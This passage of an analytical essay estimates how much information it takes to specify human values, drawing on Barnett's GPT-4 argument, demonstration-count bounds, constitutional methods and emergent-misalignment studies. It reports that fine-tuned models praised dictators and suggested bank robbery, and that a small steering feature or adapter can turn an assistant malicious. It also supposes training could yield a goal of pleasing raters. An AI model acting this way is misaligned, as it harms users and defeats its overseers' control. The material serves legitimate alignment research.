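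Christiano's definition doesn't need such a rule, because it never separates Rosa's planner from her reward. If Rosa were the person in the recordings, the definition would use whatever she would submit after unlimited reflection, and she would decide for herself which of her choices were mistakes. The planner-reward result therefore doesn't apply to it directly, but the definition still contains the normative assumption that her final answer in this particular environment is the one that counts. She might have reached a different answer in a different environment, or by thinking about topics in a different order. CEV contains assumptions of the same kind. When Yudkowsky sets aside Fred's hatred of Steve and keeps his belief that hatred never justifies killing, he is deciding which part of Fred is the mistake. Most people would agree with him, but an AI couldn't have inferred that choice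 from Fred's behaviour alone.

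## Describing values with the help of a trained language model

A definition that points to people leaves the machine to work out what those people want. A language model trained on a large share of human writing can answer questions about right and wrong in plain words, which suggests that training has already done some of this work. A developer who has such a model M needs to supply only K(V | M) bits, the number of extra bits needed to specify human values V when M is given as input.

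That number could be very small. The question "Is this outcome good?" has 21 characters, or 168 bits, and a program that sends the model this question and a description of an outcome takes a few lines. A developer who doesn't already have the model must also count its length.

The few lines describe V only if the model's answers are right. People disagree about how accurate those answers are, and about whether a program like this would help build a safe AI.

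### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the model had made one part of the problem look easier than Yudkowsky's institute had expected. The institute's researchers had written for years about "value identification", the problem of finding a function that separates valuable outcomes from the rest accurately enough for a powerful system to optimise it safely. One of them, Nate Soares, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

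GPT-4 generally does what its users mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett therefore doesn't expect AIs of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. He distinguishes an AI that understands human values from a function that people can use. An AI that understood them perfectly might still lie or stay silent, but anyone can ask GPT-4 about an outcome and read the answer. His standard is the judgement of an ordinary person, and he said he might bet against people who doubted that AIs would soon meet it.

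Linch, a commenter whose summary Barnett largely endorsed, imagines that in 2000 somebody had written a 100-line Python program that specified human values perfectly, without exploiting anything odd in Python. Linch argues that everyone should then have concluded that human values weren't very complex, and thinks GPT-4 is roughly such a program. In this view, part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, specifies human values about as well as a person at the 85th percentile understands them, and the specification holds up in nearly all practical cases where nobody is trying to trick the model. Since GPT-4 knows a great deal besides ethics, Linch infers that human values are probably not much more complex than GPT-4 and may be far simpler.

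The allowance about weights is large. A hundred lines of 80 characters hold 64,000 bits, and even a small model with 8 billion one-byte weights holds a million times as many. GPT-4 is therefore evidence against the most extreme view, that only a detailed simulation of many people deliberating together could specify what is good. It is little evidence about whether human values would fit on a page, or in a thousand pages.

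Barnett later wrote that he cares less about simplicity than about the fact that developers now have an explicit representation of human values, which takes little computation and which they can use to give an AI accurate feedback during training. This claim is about whether values can be specified in practice, and it could be true however many bits they take to describe. Barnett also quotes a remark from Arbital that fits his claim, that a function that worked out human values from evidence could plausibly be much simpler than the values written out directly. The same entry added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately refuted every such function anyone had proposed.

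### Models and genomes

Another commenter compared the size of GPT-4 with that of the human genome. Yudkowsky's evolutionary essay traces human values to natural selection, so the commenter reasons that those values must be far less complicated than our DNA. The commenter estimates that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times the genome's size and is not surprised that it can represent human values, but would be surprised if a model much smaller than the genome could. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so the factor of 1,000 is a guess.

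At one byte per weight, a model the size of the whole genome would have 775 million weights, and one the size of the DNA under selection would have about 63 million. The genome produces values only after a childhood, so its length is an upper bound on K(values | environment). A trained model's weights, however, already contain what it learned from its data, so their length is an upper bound on K(values) itself, to the extent that the model's answers are accurate. A 63 MB model that judged outcomes as well as most people do would therefore be a stronger result than any the genome argument offers.

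### How many features?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* counts the features of the world that human values depend on, rather than bits. Its figure of 20 billion demonstrations comes from a formula, and deriving that formula shows what the figure means.

Abbeel and Ng consider a learner who watches an expert and tries to do nearly as well. The expert's reward at each step is a weighted sum of k features, such as "nobody is hurt", each scored from 0 to 1. If the learner's behaviour produces the same average total for every feature as the expert's, it earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't have to discover them. It only has to estimate k averages from m demonstrations.

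Each later step counts for less by a factor γ, which means that no feature's total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). A standard inequality for averages then says that the chance of any of the k estimates being wrong by more than ε/(2√k) is at most

$$2k \exp\left(-\frac{m\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}{2k}\right).$$

To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

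The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The planning horizon is about 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and about 10 when γ = 0.9.

| Features k | Demonstrations, looking 10 steps ahead | Demonstrations, looking 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 210 million | 21 billion |

In both columns, multiplying the number of features by 100 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 177. The formula guarantees that this many demonstrations are enough, but a learner might succeed with far fewer. The post mistakenly treats these figures as the minimum a learner needs, and concludes from them that learning complex values would be hopeless.

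The post also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total discounted reward over a long horizon can reach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an error of 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would mean ε = 10, which divides the number of demonstrations by 10,000. With 1,000 features, the formula then gives about 2.1 million demonstrations, or one from every 4,000 people alive. This correction does not change the ratio of 177, but the claim that complex values are unlearnable no longer holds.

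The formula also starts from a list of features that somebody has already defined. A thousand weights of 16 bits each take only 16,000 bits, or half a page of Python, but that total excludes the bits needed to define features such as "nobody is hurt."

The commenter who compared goodness with elephants made the same point about a single direction in a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it processes text. The reader who had cited the direction as evidence of simplicity agreed that what a model "thinks of goodness" lies in the weights connecting that direction to all the others. This reader wanted to measure the fraction of a model's weights that deals with a given concept, because that would be the concept's real length. Nobody in the discussion had such a measurement.

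Both sides can therefore accept that it takes little information to point to goodness once the model is available. The post quotes a study that supports this. Preference training changed a model's activations, and keeping only four components of that change, which made up about 15% of its total variation, reproduced nearly all of the training's effect. Such a small change presumably works because the model already had most of the relevant concepts before the training.

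Having human-like concepts may also make values easier to learn. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected people's judgements of actions on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. They then trained agents to choose among actions, using those judgements as rewards. Agents that represented the similarity between actions more as people do made fewer harmful choices while learning and generalised better to new actions.

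The post predicts that if human values really have about ten dimensions, a program that learns from pairwise comparisons should stop improving much after about 150 of them. It also attributes the narrow channels to evolution, but the commenter who raised the elephant has a good objection. Any effective learner needs a strong preference for simple solutions, or it would get stuck on bad ones, so human values might be fairly simple even without a bottleneck in the genome.

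### How small a change turns a model bad

The evidence for a general goodness direction comes mostly from research on emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained, or fine-tuned, an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 that the researchers had fixed beforehand. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

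In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice. They used the model GPT-4o to write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a copy trained on bad car advice that suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

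Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations into patterns from a dictionary, here of 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 patterns whose activity rose most after the bad training and tested the top ones by adding them to the activations or subtracting them. The pattern with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed the bad behaviour.

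Naming one pattern out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits, plus one bit for its sign and a few more for its strength. About 30 bits are therefore enough for somebody who has GPT-4o and the dictionary to turn a helpful assistant into something like a villain. Somebody without the dictionary has to write out the direction itself. In Qwen2.5-14B, the model Nadaf used, a direction has 5,120 numbers, which take up about 82,000 bits, or 10 KB, at 16 bits each.

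Training can make the change with almost as little information. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced emergent misalignment in the same model with a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that changes part of the network along one direction. For a part with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, such an adapter has 10,240 numbers, compared with 14 billion in the model. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in o3-mini, another OpenAI model, using reinforcement learning, which supplies only a score for each answer and no text to imitate. Because a score carries so little information, they call general misalignment "easy to specify", and they suggest that training may draw on a representation already present in the model.

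Nadaf tested this suggestion on a model that had not yet been fine-tuned to misbehave. He had it read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences from four unrelated fields overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared part throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results come from one model, and removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf's copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the classroom version, so they did not reproduce the contrast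 that defined the original experiment.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the picture of a single switch is too simple. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, questions nearer the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

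Li and colleagues also compared the misalignment directions that different datasets produce, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. A direction that represented badness in general shouldn't behave like this. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that one direction separates aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy in four families of models, but all four were trained on insecure code. Its behavioural test counted code in answers to questions that weren't about code, which is hardly a moral fault.

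Model size also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, among models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, training on insecure code reliably caused misalignment only in those above 200 billion. Bad advice can misalign small models too, so the threshold may apply only to code. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes internal patterns that become less active after bad training, and restoring some of them realigns the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

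I expect these qualifications to affect what the bits select more than how many bits are needed. Whether it takes one direction or a few dozen, the addition to the model is tiny. But the judges in these experiments were looking for praise of dictators and plans for bank robberies, which almost any account of human values excludes. Separating a decent assistant from an openly malicious one is the easy part of describing what people care about. The experiments didn't test whether the same direction would separate a good future from one that lacks a single item on Frankena's list.

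### Compressing preferences into principles

A developer can also describe values to a model in sentences. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution, and developers train on its judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the method. They started with pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one, and looked for the constitution c of at most n principles that best helps a model M to reproduce those choices:

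$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}(\text{people's choices},\ M\text{'s choices given } c) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n.$$

This is close to conditional complexity with a tolerance for error, except that it fixes the length and minimises the error.

The program shows a model each pair of outputs and asks it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each principle predicts people's choices. It then discards principles that rarely apply or don't help predict the choices.

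A model that already agrees with most people gains little from a constitution, so the more informative test reversed every choice in the data. Findeis and colleagues used 65 pairs to write the constitution and another 65 to test it. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one. With 324 pairs for each purpose, the figures were 34% and 61%. A one-line instruction telling GPT-4o to reverse its usual choice, which conveys only one bit of information, would have scored slightly higher than the constitution, at about 73% and 66%, if GPT-4o had followed it perfectly.

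GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions. Anthropic's Claude models used one of the constitutions better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though with some loss. The usefulness of a short description therefore depends on the model that reads it, as the conditioning on M in K(V | M) implies.

A constitution can also be longer than the choices it explains. The principle about politeness has 29 characters, or 232 bits, while a list of which answer won in each of 65 pairs takes 65 bits. But the principle applies even to pairs nobody has judged yet.

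Some principles the method finds are not what people would call their values. The principle of choosing the overly long response predicted 57% of the choices it applied to in one large collection, and the principle of choosing a numbered list predicted 73% in another. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and that none proves why people chose as they did. They call the result a lossy compression, meaning that some choices can't be recovered from it.

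Developers also write such documents by hand. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, publish constitutions or specifications that set out how their models should behave. At six characters a word, counting spaces, a document of 25,000 words would take 1.2 million bits, or 150 KB. That is slightly more than Byrnes's three thousand lines of pseudocode would take, and about 1/400 of the DNA under selection. Much shorter texts also have some effect. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models generalised from principles as broad as "do what's best for humanity".

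| Description | What comes free | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern from OpenAI's dictionary | GPT-4o and the dictionary | 21 bits, plus sign and strength |
| "Do what's best for humanity" | A trained chat model | 216 bits |
| One direction written out | Qwen2.5-14B | 82,000 bits |
| A 25,000-word constitution | A trained chat model | 1.2 million bits |
| A model with 8 billion one-byte weights | Only the code that runs it | 64 billion bits |

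The first four lengths are all far smaller than the last, so nearly all the information is in the model. A longer constitution mainly settles cases that the model's concepts leave open, such as how to weigh a user's privacy against another person's safety.

### Familiar cases and whose values

Nearly all the evidence that models judge well comes from situations that people already write about. The definition of a description length for values requires a program to be nearly right in every situation, which a small average error doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model wrongly gives its top rating to one terrible outcome in every million. Someone who asks it a thousand questions has a 0.1% chance of meeting one. A powerful AI that searches a billion possible outcomes for the highest rating will find about a thousand of them. Linch claims reliability only where nobody is trying to trick the model,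 which excludes this case, because a system that optimises the model's ratings has the same effect as someone trying to trick it.

The ratings also depend on whose judgment they represent. Barnett's standard is the average person, which hides disagreement between people. Findeis and colleagues wrote three-principle constitutions for two individual users, and each helped a model to predict that user's choices but not the other's. When they compared people born in two different regions, the constitutions for one group favoured concise answers, while those for the other often favoured more detailed ones. These are differences of taste, but the same method would presumably produce different constitutions for people who disagree about euthanasia.

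A model that reproduces present judgements also leaves out whatever people would conclude after reflection. Barnett doesn't think this weakens his argument, because he treats coherent extrapolated volition as an aspiration for an ideal world, not the minimum for survival. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that by calling alignment difficult he means that developers can't yet count on getting an AI that won't kill nearly everyone. A powerful AI that acted on average human judgement would easily meet that standard.

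### Knowing and adopting

Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett concerns that last condition. As in his 2024 note, he distinguishes predicting what people approve of from getting anything into an AI's preferences. He thinks the complexity of human values makes the second task harder and more dangerous than inserting a single bit would be.

A commenter under Barnett's essay rephrased the problem in terms of conditional complexity. If a capable model already represents everything that people write about, the relevant length is that of a goal G given the model, K(G | M). Training then tends to produce whichever goal is simplest by this measure among those that score well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of each goal is proportional to 2 to the power −K(G | M), that "do what is good" takes 20 bits, and that "do what the raters will approve" takes 15. The second goal is then

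$$2^{20-15} = 32$$

times as likely as the first, though both are very short and both earn high marks in training. A low K(V | M) is therefore good news only if no rival goal is shorter still.

Another participant summarised Barnett's side as having a very short message that points to roughly human values, namely code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Defenders replied that a stranger on the phone would lack context, think too slowly and understand less than the AI, whereas a language model built into the AI would share its concepts and its train of thought. This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer the critic's point that somebody still has to explain how the answer comes to control a system more capable than the one that gives it.

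Barnett's defenders also ask how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences without having them. Nobody in the discussion had a test that both sides accepted. The commenter Vojta Kovarik grants that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He thinks the difficulty is making powerful AIs care robustly, meaning that they care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, generalise correctly to new situations, and keep behaving well when they pursue their goals much harder.

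Emergent misalignment shows how easily a model can come to act against what it knows. A copy of GPT-4o that recommends bank robbery after training on bad car advice has presumably not forgotten that robbery is wrong, since the training data never mentioned robbery. The change also takes little training to reverse. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned copy back to 0% misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a similar recovery after about 40 examples of good financial advice, but the effect largely disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones, so some quick recoveries may depend on superficial features of the data. If a few examples can make a model's behaviour better or worse, its good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave after further training.

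Critics of Barnett add that human values may be the wrong thing to point to first. One participant would rather give an AI goals such as having a low impact on the world, and thinks ordinary writing doesn't contain them because people don't have such values. The reply was that people do discuss these ideas, so a language model can represent them, at least roughly. Even when a goal is easy to state, an AI may not adopt it. A sentence or two is usually enough to tell a model which tasks it may carry out, far less than it would take to describe human values, but the model may not keep to that limit.
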